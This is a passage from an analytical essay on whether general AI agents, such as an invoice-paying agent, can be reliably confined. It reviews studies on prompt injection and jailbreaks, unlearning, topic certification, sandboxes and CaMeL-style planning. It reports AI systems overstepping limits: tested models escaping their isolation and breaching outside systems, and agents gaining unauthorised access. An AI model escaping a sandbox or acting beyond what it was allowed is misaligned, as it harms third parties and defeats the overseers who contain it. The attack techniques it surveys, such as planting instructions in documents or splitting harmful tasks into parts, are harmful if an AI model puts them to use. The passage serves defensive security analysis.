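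FAR.AI calls its results "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since it tried only a sample of attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, had already reported a jailbreak of one of the two models that resisted the toolkit. Both results can be right, because a model that withstands one set of automated attacks may still be vulnerable to a different method, or to one that works only on a few requests. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

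These results are little evidence of how well a model keeps to an operator's own limits. The strongest safeguards protect against weapons and hacking, and a classifier trained to recognise questions about pathogens will not flag the employee who invents a fraud drill to get a bank transfer. The operator has to rely on the model's general tendency to put the operator's instructions first. In Lei and colleagues' tests of off-topic questions, that tendency was strong in some models and collapsed in others when the question was disguised.

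### How well agents resist planted instructions

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest on prompt injection with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. Each scenario gave the agent a harmless job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and let the contestant write part of what the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal it in its answer to the user.

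The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents did harm much more often than that, because a harmful action did not count as a success if the agent's answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer met the contest's conditions in about 53 per cent of those cases. For Opus 4.5 that share was only 23.7 per cent, so it did harm roughly four times as often as the contestants succeeded against it. The contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants were evidently not running out of attacks that worked.

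A thief writing to the invoice agent would find it harder than the contestants did, because they could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on all the other models tested, between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues infer that such attacks exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. This supports the causal claim in premise 3, that the fault belongs to the kind of system and not to one product. Yet attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the worst model as against the best, so developers can evidently reduce the fault a great deal without removing it.

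Attackers also seem to succeed more often by planting instructions in documents than by asking directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 22 models, in which planted instructions had an average success rate of 27.1 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. For its Opus 5 system card, Anthropic tested models against 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest, chosen because they had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5, 5.5 per cent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is comparing its own product with a rival's, although it ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others as their developers offer them to the public.

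A fixed set of attacks overstates the robustness of a model that has adapted to that style of attack, so Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had improved by practising on earlier models. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56 per cent of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios. Probes reduced these figures to 0.18 per cent and 4 scenarios.

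The best results came from agents that use a web browser. Professional testers' attacks worked against Opus 5 in 11 of 129 scenarios when Anthropic switched the safeguards off, and in none with both kinds of classifier running. For Mythos 5, the number fell from 71 to none. The Decoder suggested from these results that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. But zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 per cent, even if attackers use only attacks like the ones tested, and criminals will look for others.

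Progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards. Against Mythos 5 without safeguards, 0.45 per cent of attempts succeeded in the coding test and 29.7 per cent in the browser test, so an operator cannot assume that a model that is safe in one job will be safe in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but notes one exception, in which the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

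### Which measure bears on confinement

An agent's resistance to attack can be measured by whether any attack succeeds, how much effort or money a successful attack takes, or how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. An agent may be vulnerable to some attack even though successful attacks are difficult and rare in ordinary use.

Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, in effect applies the first. He rejects the argument that, since no security is perfect, a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is good enough. Parameterised queries, correctly used, stop SQL injection every time, and nobody could safely run a database on a fix that worked 99 times in 100. His argument is strong where attackers can keep trying, because they can search for the remaining 1 per cent, whereas accidents hit it only by chance. VentureBeat reports that attacks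 on an Opus 4.6 agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent by the 200th with safeguards.

Premise 3 uses the word "reliably", and a lock can be reliable even if a skilled burglar could open it. If confinement had to be guaranteed, almost every agent that reads strangers' text would fail on the first measure. Whether a planted instruction could ever succeed matters less to suppliers than whether an attacker is likely to make one succeed.

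Cost is more informative because it can be compared with what the thief could gain. An attack that costs $14,000 to develop loses money if it diverts only one $500 bill, but the thief can send the same text to thousands of companies that use the same agent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A model that resists nearly all attempts may therefore offer little protection against a text already known to work, until the developer discovers and blocks it.

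The third measure comes closest to the harm that third parties suffer, but none of these tests measures it. If the invoice agent read 100,000 bills a year and one in 10,000 carried a planted instruction, it would face 10 attacks a year. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, the rate for a single attempt against Opus 5, the company would lose a payment about once in 50 years. At 16 per cent, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in the contest, it would lose one or two a year. The share of bills with planted instructions is invented, and the real share would rise if thieves learned that the method made money.

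A low rate in ordinary service is therefore weak evidence of confinement. The agent may resist attack, or few criminals may have tried. The difficulty of an attack and the success rate of a persistent attacker are better evidence about the agent itself. They also matter in normal use, because an accounts mailbox is open to strangers and some of them will be thieves. An agent that reads only records written by the company's own staff would not need to pass such a severe test, though it would still need to withstand the employee with the fraud drill.

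## Models with fewer abilities

An employee who jailbreaks the invoice agent can get a phishing email from it only because the underlying model can write one. A model with fewer abilities would be open to fewer kinds of misuse. Developers can train a small model for one job, keep dangerous material out of a general model's training data, remove abilities after training, or train a general model to answer only on its topic.

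### Small specialised models

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) favours specialised systems partly for their robustness and security. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that a system can usually do better at a task if it devotes no capacity to unrelated ones. Yet most operators choose general models, perhaps not for purely economic reasons.

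In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observed that the best systems in any one field were general ones, and tested a possible explanation on small neural networks. Each network received a string of 0s and 1s and had to report whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even. The simple versions covered four positions each, and a compound version covered all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on both kinds, 27 learned the compound version, while none of the 40 trained on the compound version alone had learned it after two billion examples. The first group had probably learned the simple checks and then combined them.

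An invoice model might similarly need to train on a wide range of ordinary text before it could understand a supplier's complaint. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle contrived and point out that a self-driving car does not need to train on a broad body of text.

Developers can also start with a general model and cut it down. *Pruning* deletes parts of the network, and further training on the narrow task repairs the damage. Michaud and colleagues specialised a small Llama model in Python code this way, with less data than they needed to train a specialist from scratch. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model's skills overlap. They did not test what else their pruned language models could do, so pruning may make a model smaller without removing the abilities that worried the operator.

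### Leaving material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained general models from scratch on data that excluded most of the biology relevant to weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A milder filter used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

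The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also held up well when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology, whereas a few hundred steps had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. Removing words and phrases also made the models slightly worse at biology,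 the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

Filtering also made it easier to teach a model to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model that had never seen the medical words refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar.

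A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered the biology questions well, and an agent with a web browser could find such passages itself. *Circuit breaking* is a form of training that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects, so that its output breaks down. Adding it largely prevented the filtered models from using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

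Filtering the training data is of little use to the company with the invoice agent, which buys a finished model and has no say in that data. A developer couldn't filter out the knowledge a thief would exploit either, because the agent needs to understand invoices, bank details and payments to do its job.

### Removing abilities afterwards

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. One widely used method, RMU, retrains the model until its internal activity on unwanted text looks random, while keeping its activity on other text unchanged.

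Most evidence suggests that the knowledge is easy to restore. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of a model's performance on hazardous biology questions returned after 200 training steps, and that none of the methods it tested, including its own, was robust to such retraining. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy after modest retraining. Some other methods seemed to resist retraining only because they had damaged the model so badly that it no longer worked properly on anything.

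The thief who emails an invoice cannot retrain a model that runs on the vendor's computers, so these attacks matter most for models that anyone can download. But an operator could undo unlearning by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that further training on harmless data can bring forgotten content back, and companies often train models on their own documents. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per parameter, a common way to run it more cheaply.

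Newer work is more encouraging. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) changes how unlearning adjusts the model's parameters. The researchers retrained their models on a tenth of the forgotten material, then measured how easily they could extract the rest. The change made extraction harder for every type of unlearning they tried, and the best result was close to that of a model never trained on the material. The attack was limited, and a more determined one might recover more.

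Unlearning also damages knowledge that people want to keep. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning, so a change aimed at one tends to spread to the other. Even precise removal would take the knowledge away from everyone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts this with safety training, which lets a model adjust its response to how legitimate a request seems, though it can judge this only from what the user writes.

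### Training a model to keep to its topic

A developer can leave the model's abilities alone and train it to use them only for its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), using models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They tried a written instruction to refuse requests outside the job, training on examples of correct answers and refusals, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and circuit breaking. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to accept or reject each request.

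Requests unlike any in the training examples were the hardest to get the model to refuse. In one test, the model was supposed to accept only six kinds of language task, such as summarising news. After training on example answers and refusals, it refused 28 per cent of unfamiliar off-topic requests, compared with 42 per cent when it had the written instruction alone. It refused 79 per cent with circuit breaking and 91 per cent with the probe, but the probe also turned away 19 per cent of legitimate requests. Training on examples worked much better when the examples of what to refuse were more varied.

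Yunis and colleagues then tested one of the models with attacks such as false instructions, encoded text and automatically rewritten prompts. Circuit breaking and the probe held up best, while the written instruction and the training on example answers did badly. Circuit breaking changed the model's internal activity throughout the prompt, whereas the training on examples changed it only near the end, which may have left more ways around it. The researchers concluded that none of the methods of restricting the model was "even close to perfect". Those were small models from 2024, but Lei and colleagues tested newer ones and concluded that even the strongest fell far short of reliability. Even a high refusal rate on known tricks would not guarantee that a model refuses new ones.

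### A guarantee for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model *L* and a small guide model *G*, which they train only on text from the permitted topic. *L* reads the user's prompt *x* and proposes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long. *L*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *L* gives this answer to this prompt. *G*(*y*) is the probability that the guide would produce the same answer without any prompt. The system releases the answer only if

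log₂ [*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*,

where the operator chooses *k* to set how strict the check is. If the answer fails, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

An off-topic answer usually fails because *L* finds it likely and *G* finds it very unlikely. The check also limits what any attacker can achieve. The system can release *y* only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), so the chance of producing and releasing it on one try cannot exceed that amount. With *T* tries, the chance is at most *T* times as large. If *M* is the combined system, then for every possible prompt *x*,

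*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The right-hand side does not contain *x*. A jailbreak can change what *L* proposes, but it cannot raise this upper bound, because the guide does not take the prompt as input.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, *k* is 2 and the system tries once. Emde and colleagues illustrate their method with a general model that gives each token a probability of 0.1, and a guide that gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The ratio per token is 2 for the on-topic answer and 10 for the off-topic one. With *k* at 2, the system accepts ratios up to 4, so it releases the on-topic answer and blocks the off-topic one. Another prompt might make *L* less likely to give the off-topic answer, which could then pass the check. Even so, the probability that the system gives that answer could never exceed 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

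Limiting off-topic answers also makes the system refuse some legitimate requests. In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues limited the probability of any off-topic answer in their test set to at most 1 in 100,000. The system rejected 15 per cent of legitimate answers. On a standard medical test, the general model scored 73.4 per cent by itself and 66.7 per cent under this limit. With a limit of 1 in 10 billion, the score fell to 47.7 per cent. Allowing five tries roughly halved the wrongful refusals at some settings and raised the limit only fivefold.

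The guarantee is also limited because it covers each answer separately. If a million wordings would all give a criminal the same useful advice, the ceiling on the chance of getting any one of them could be a million times higher than the ceiling for a single wording. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every forbidden answer, so they check a finite sample. Another problem is that the guide does not take the prompt into account. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but the system might also release it to someone who asks how often to shower.

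### From topics to actions

Emde and colleagues certified only written answers. But an agent acts by producing text that names a tool and its inputs, so an operator could in principle train a guide on records of proper payments and apply the same check to its actions.

A payment command might have ten fixed tokens and an eight-digit account number, leaving out the amount. The guide gives the fixed tokens a probability of 1, but for an unfamiliar account it gives each digit a probability of one in ten, so *G*(*y*) is 1 in 100 million. With *k* at 2 and one try, the ceiling is about 690, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With *k* at 0.5, the ceiling is about 5 in a million for a payment to any particular unfamiliar account. But that setting blocks any command whose probability under *L* is more than 512 times its probability under the guide. If the company had 1,000 suppliers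 that it paid equally often, the guide would give each of them a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the system would block nearly every genuine payment to which *L* gave a probability close to 1.

A line of ordinary code that checks the account number against the finance manager's list would do better, since it would block every payment to an unlisted account and none to a listed supplier. The guide also could not detect a false bill from a listed supplier, because the command to pay £9,000 is the same whether or not the company owes the money. Limiting topics is therefore a poor way to limit actions, because it restricts how unusual a command can be, but a payment's authorisation depends on facts outside the command.

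### Harmful abilities made of harmless ones

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper problem with removing abilities. A model that has lost one method of making a dangerous chemical may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it retains, or find another route. The paper argues that capable models could do this but does not measure how often they do. The argument also applies to filtering, and it becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning.

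An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts and combine the results. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, 2026) found that agents usually refuse a harmful task when they receive it whole, but refuse much less often when they receive it in harmless-looking parts.

The invoice agent needs no dangerous knowledge to commit fraud. Its job includes reading emails, updating suppliers' records and sending payments, which together are enough to pay a thief. A developer could prevent this by removing the ability to update records or send payments, but then the agent could not do its job. Removing everything the model has learned about payment fraud might make matters worse, because the agent would be less able to recognise a suspicious change of bank details.

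Limiting a model's abilities works better against misuse that has nothing to do with its job. A company loses nothing if its invoice agent knows no virology. Phishing is harder to prevent this way, because an agent that writes to suppliers about missing order numbers has to be able to write a polite business email asking a stranger for information, which is most of what a phishing email requires.

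This affects the causal claim in premise 3, that general agents fail because of their nature. A small model trained only on invoices would still read the company's instructions and the supplier's text as one sequence, so a hidden request to change an account number might work on it too. None of these researchers tested such a model. If it were just as easy to mislead, the fault would lie in using language models to act on strangers' text, and the objection would apply to specialised agents as well as general ones.

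## Sandboxes and permissions

An operator who cannot make a model ignore text from strangers can still limit what the agent can do in response, for example by having the payment tool refuse payments to unlisted accounts. These limits do not depend on the model following instructions, and the ideas behind them are decades older than language models.

### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

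Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can control which files the program reads, but the program might still pass what it learns to its owner. Preventing this is the *confinement problem*. Lampson was concerned only with information leaks, whereas premise 3 is about keeping an agent within its whole scope.

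A program that never calls another program cannot leak its customer's data, but Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical. He therefore let a confined program call others if each was either trustworthy or confined as well. Even the bill for using the program could carry a coded message to the program's owner. Blocking every such route may take a lot of resources, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may prefer to limit how much gets out.

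Lampson also noted that the program might do its job badly. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, although the customer would have the wrong results as evidence for a claim. He described confinement as "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs. This is a reason to apply premise 3 to the whole system, not just the model.

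The rule of *least privilege* comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it is as relevant to overreach as to attacks. They also recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it, and that sensitive operations require two keys, which different people can hold. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and that their principles would only make the flaws fewer and less serious.

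Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a program that can run, would save a report in any file the user named. It also had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user named the billing file for the report, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler had permissions from both the user and the company, and no way to keep them separate.

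Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users would hand the compiler a token for the report file, but would have none for the billing records. The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has the company's authority over the bank account while a stranger's bill supplies the account number. A payment tool built on capabilities would accept only tokens issued by the finance manager, one for each listed supplier. A thief could still write an account number on a bill, but the agent could not use it to pay anyone.

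### How operators limit agents today

The sandbox around an agent is often a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A *network allow-list* lets the machine contact only listed outside addresses. A *narrow credential* is a password or digital key that gives access only to what the task requires. The operator can require a person's approval for risky steps, such as deleting a database.

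*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers on such limits, describes one system that withdraws each permission once the part of the task that needed it is over. The survey also supports Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse access by default. Researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed until an agent or an attacker uses it, whereas a gap in a list of permitted actions makes the agent fail at a legitimate step, and somebody notices.

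Strict limits make agents slower and less convenient to use. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) reports that Microsoft faced this tradeoff with its Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control from the model to the software that runs it. Many operators have had cruder options. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that agents routinely had either unrestricted file access or a workflow that kept stopping for approval.

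Operators are also giving agents more access as they come to trust them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. An operator can follow the rule of least privilege and still have a dangerous agent, because bigger jobs require more access.

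### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

An agent has the same ordinary permissions whether it is following the company's instructions or a thief's. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is meant to separate the two. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

The planning model receives the operator's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the material the agent will read. It writes the whole plan as a short computer program. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return information such as a name or a number. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and who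 may read it, and checks these labels against the operator's policies before every tool call.

The invoice agent's plan might be to open each new message, have the second model extract the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, look up the account on the finance manager's list, and pay if the bill is due. The thief's hidden sentence about a new bank would reach only the second model. It might corrupt the amount that model returns, but it could not make the agent change the supplier's account, because the plan has no such step.

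CaMeLoT, one of several successors from 2026, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of the states that the agent could pass through, and a program called a model checker examines every path. One of its sample rules is

**AG**(*send money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient tainted* ∨ *amount tainted*)).

**AG** means "in every state along every path", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. So whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. If a path breaks this rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan.

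This rule would stop the thief, but it would also stop the invoice agent from paying anyone, because the amount always comes from a supplier's bill. The company would have to either take the amount from its own records, such as a purchase order, or let the bill set it and accept the risk.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 paper, credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all prompt injections in a standard test while keeping task performance comparable. More recent measurements confirm the security but show a larger drop in task performance.

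Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested teams of agents in which one agent delegates work to others. They made 949 runs with planted instructions for each of five models in each set-up. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when every agent used it. Most of the improvement came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. But these were fixed attacks, and a new one might get past a model's training, whereas CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

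The few attacks that still succeeded did so when one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues' own version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel, and no attack in the test succeeded against it. They acknowledge that the interpreter can still fail to track some indirect influences on a value, so the protection depends on how well the software enforces it.

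They measured the loss in performance on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the planning model had to settle on a plan before seeing any data. The invoice agent would likewise lose much of its advantage over a script, because it could not respond to an error that the plan did not cover.

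Stricter rules about data reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even further. *SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans first, and reports results with and without rules that keep untrusted data out of sensitive tool calls. Without the rules, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, all of them in banking tasks. With the rules, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. About half of all runs stopped because the plan broke a rule, typically by using information from an untrusted source in a more sensitive step, as paying a bill requires.

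The approach is harder still to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planning model has to prepare for everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied it to such agents, which kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. They also found that an attacker who cannot add a step to the plan may still influence which of its branches the agent takes. If the invoice agent planned to pay overdue bills without waiting for the weekly review, a thief could mark a bill as overdue to have it paid before the review.

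CaMeL was designed to stop prompt injection, not overreach. If the planning model itself decided to add an unlisted firm to the supplier list, the interpreter would carry out that step unless a policy forbade it. A fixed plan should still reduce overreach, because agents often overstep when they meet an obstacle, and an agent that must follow its plan cannot improvise a way around one. None of these tests measured that effect.

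### What the limits do for the invoice agent

Suppose the company's bank lets the agent pay only accounts on the finance manager's allow-list. The agent's credential covers only the tools its job requires and does not let it edit the list. If the agent tries to pay an unlisted account, whether to avoid a late fee or because it believes the employee with the fraud drill, the bank refuses the payment.

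Neither limit stops a wrong payment to a listed supplier, who might send the same £9,000 bill twice or charge for goods that never arrived. If the agent pays, it uses a permitted tool on a permitted target but departs from its task of paying only genuine invoices. A permission allows a type of action even when the operator doesn't want a particular instance of it. Rashidi counts this among four root causes of weakness in current systems. No paper on access control in the survey dealt with agents that take permitted but unrequested actions.

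A spending cap limits the loss without identifying the wrong payment. Suppose the bank holds any payment above £2,000 for a person to approve, and lets the agent spend no more than £50,000 a day. The £9,000 bill would go to a person. A dishonest supplier could avoid this by splitting it into five bills under £2,000, but the daily limit would still apply. If an accountant checks the payments every five working days, the agent can misdirect at most £250,000 between checks, whatever the model does.

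That figure is large because the cap has to leave room for an ordinary day's bills. Separate caps for each supplier would be tighter. If the company owes a supplier £3,000 one month and the bank caps the agent's payments to that supplier at £3,600 for the month, the agent can overpay by at most £600.

The cap resembles Lampson's less demanding alternative of limiting a leak instead of preventing it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, warns that limiting information may not limit harm, because a very short message may be enough to select a damaging outcome. A cap on money, however, directly limits financial loss. In the terms of the weapons rule, the allow-list improves the agent's aim and the cap limits the agent's effects.

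The cap mainly protects the company's money and does less for third parties. If wrong payments used up the daily limit, honest suppliers would have to wait to be paid. The cap also does not stop the agent from disclosing personal details from the mailbox in its messages to suppliers. The company could restrict the agent to fixed messages with a blank for the invoice number, but the agent could not then answer unusual questions.

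The company can confine part of the task by checking each bill against its own records. Ordinary code could release a payment only if the amount matched an approved purchase order, the warehouse had recorded the delivery, and nobody had already paid for that order. This would catch the duplicate bill and the missing goods, as long as the agent could not alter those records. It would not work for a lawyer's bill, where someone has to judge whether the work was worth the price. Permissions can therefore confine tools and targets directly, but they can confine the task only where the company can define doing it properly in terms that software can check.

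### The breach of Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got past their isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their abilities. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. In the British institute's incident that month, by contrast, the agents already had internet access and did not escape a sandbox.

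There is considerable evidence that OpenAI built and ran the boundary badly. One of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI also had not applied its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its new controls are meant to stop one compromised component from opening a way to the internet by itself, which suggests that the old design did not.

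Other evidence suggests that boundaries weaken as models improve. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

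The two explanations are compatible. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that attempts to break into many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded, so hidden flaws are not new. They also described the *work factor*, the effort needed to get past a protection compared with the attacker's resources. If a flaw would take a skilled person months to find, the same system may be secure enough against a weak model but not against a strong one. Better management could probably have stopped this breach, but it would not have removed the unknown flaws.

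OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it does not show that the sandbox was secure. A model that tries to escape less often may be just as able to succeed, and an operator who counts on it not to try is again relying on the model's cooperation.

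The invoice agent's bank limits should stay effective longer than a general sandbox, because the bank runs them on its own computers and the agent can reach them only by submitting a payment. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep protections small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, and a list of accounts with a spending cap is close to that simple. A coding agent that needs many tools and outside connections has a boundary with far more places where a flaw could go unnoticed, and its operator will have to test that boundary again with each stronger model.

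## Whether the failure is inherent, and how much is too much

According to Premise 3, agents fail because of what general agents are. Test results alone cannot establish this, even though every model in the Gray Swan contest obeyed at least one planted instruction. A defender of the premise also has to explain in what sense the fault is inherent, and how often an agent may fail before its operator can no longer claim to confine it "reliably".

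### Three senses of "inherent"

A fault is *universal* if every possible system capable of general work would have it. It is a *design fault* if all systems built the way they are today share it but a different design might avoid it. It is *local* if it comes from how one operator set up one system.

If the company lets the invoice agent edit the list of approved suppliers, the fault is local, because another company could run the same agent with the list locked. If the agent obeys a hidden sentence in a bill because its model reads everything as one sequence of text, the fault is in the design. The fault would be universal only if anything that can handle unfamiliar bills could be tricked into paying the wrong one.

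The argument requires a fault in the system's design. Lawyers condemned the V-2 for its own poor guidance, without asking whether every possible rocket must miss. A local fault is not enough, because the operator can repair it. A fault in every possible AI system is not required, and human clerks, whom companies are still allowed to employ, would probably share it.

The design fault must also belong to the whole system, not just the model. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that no current setup can confine a general agent and still let it do its job. Any resulting ban would last only until somebody found a better design.

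It can be hard to tell a local fault from a design fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) lists criticisms of the company, including its letter to Congress that called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

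Operators often make configuration mistakes like the one that let the models reach strangers' computers, so it is reasonable to count such mistakes as part of normal use. Although the setup was at fault here, an agent that is safe only when nobody makes such a mistake also has a fragile design.

### Rice's theorem

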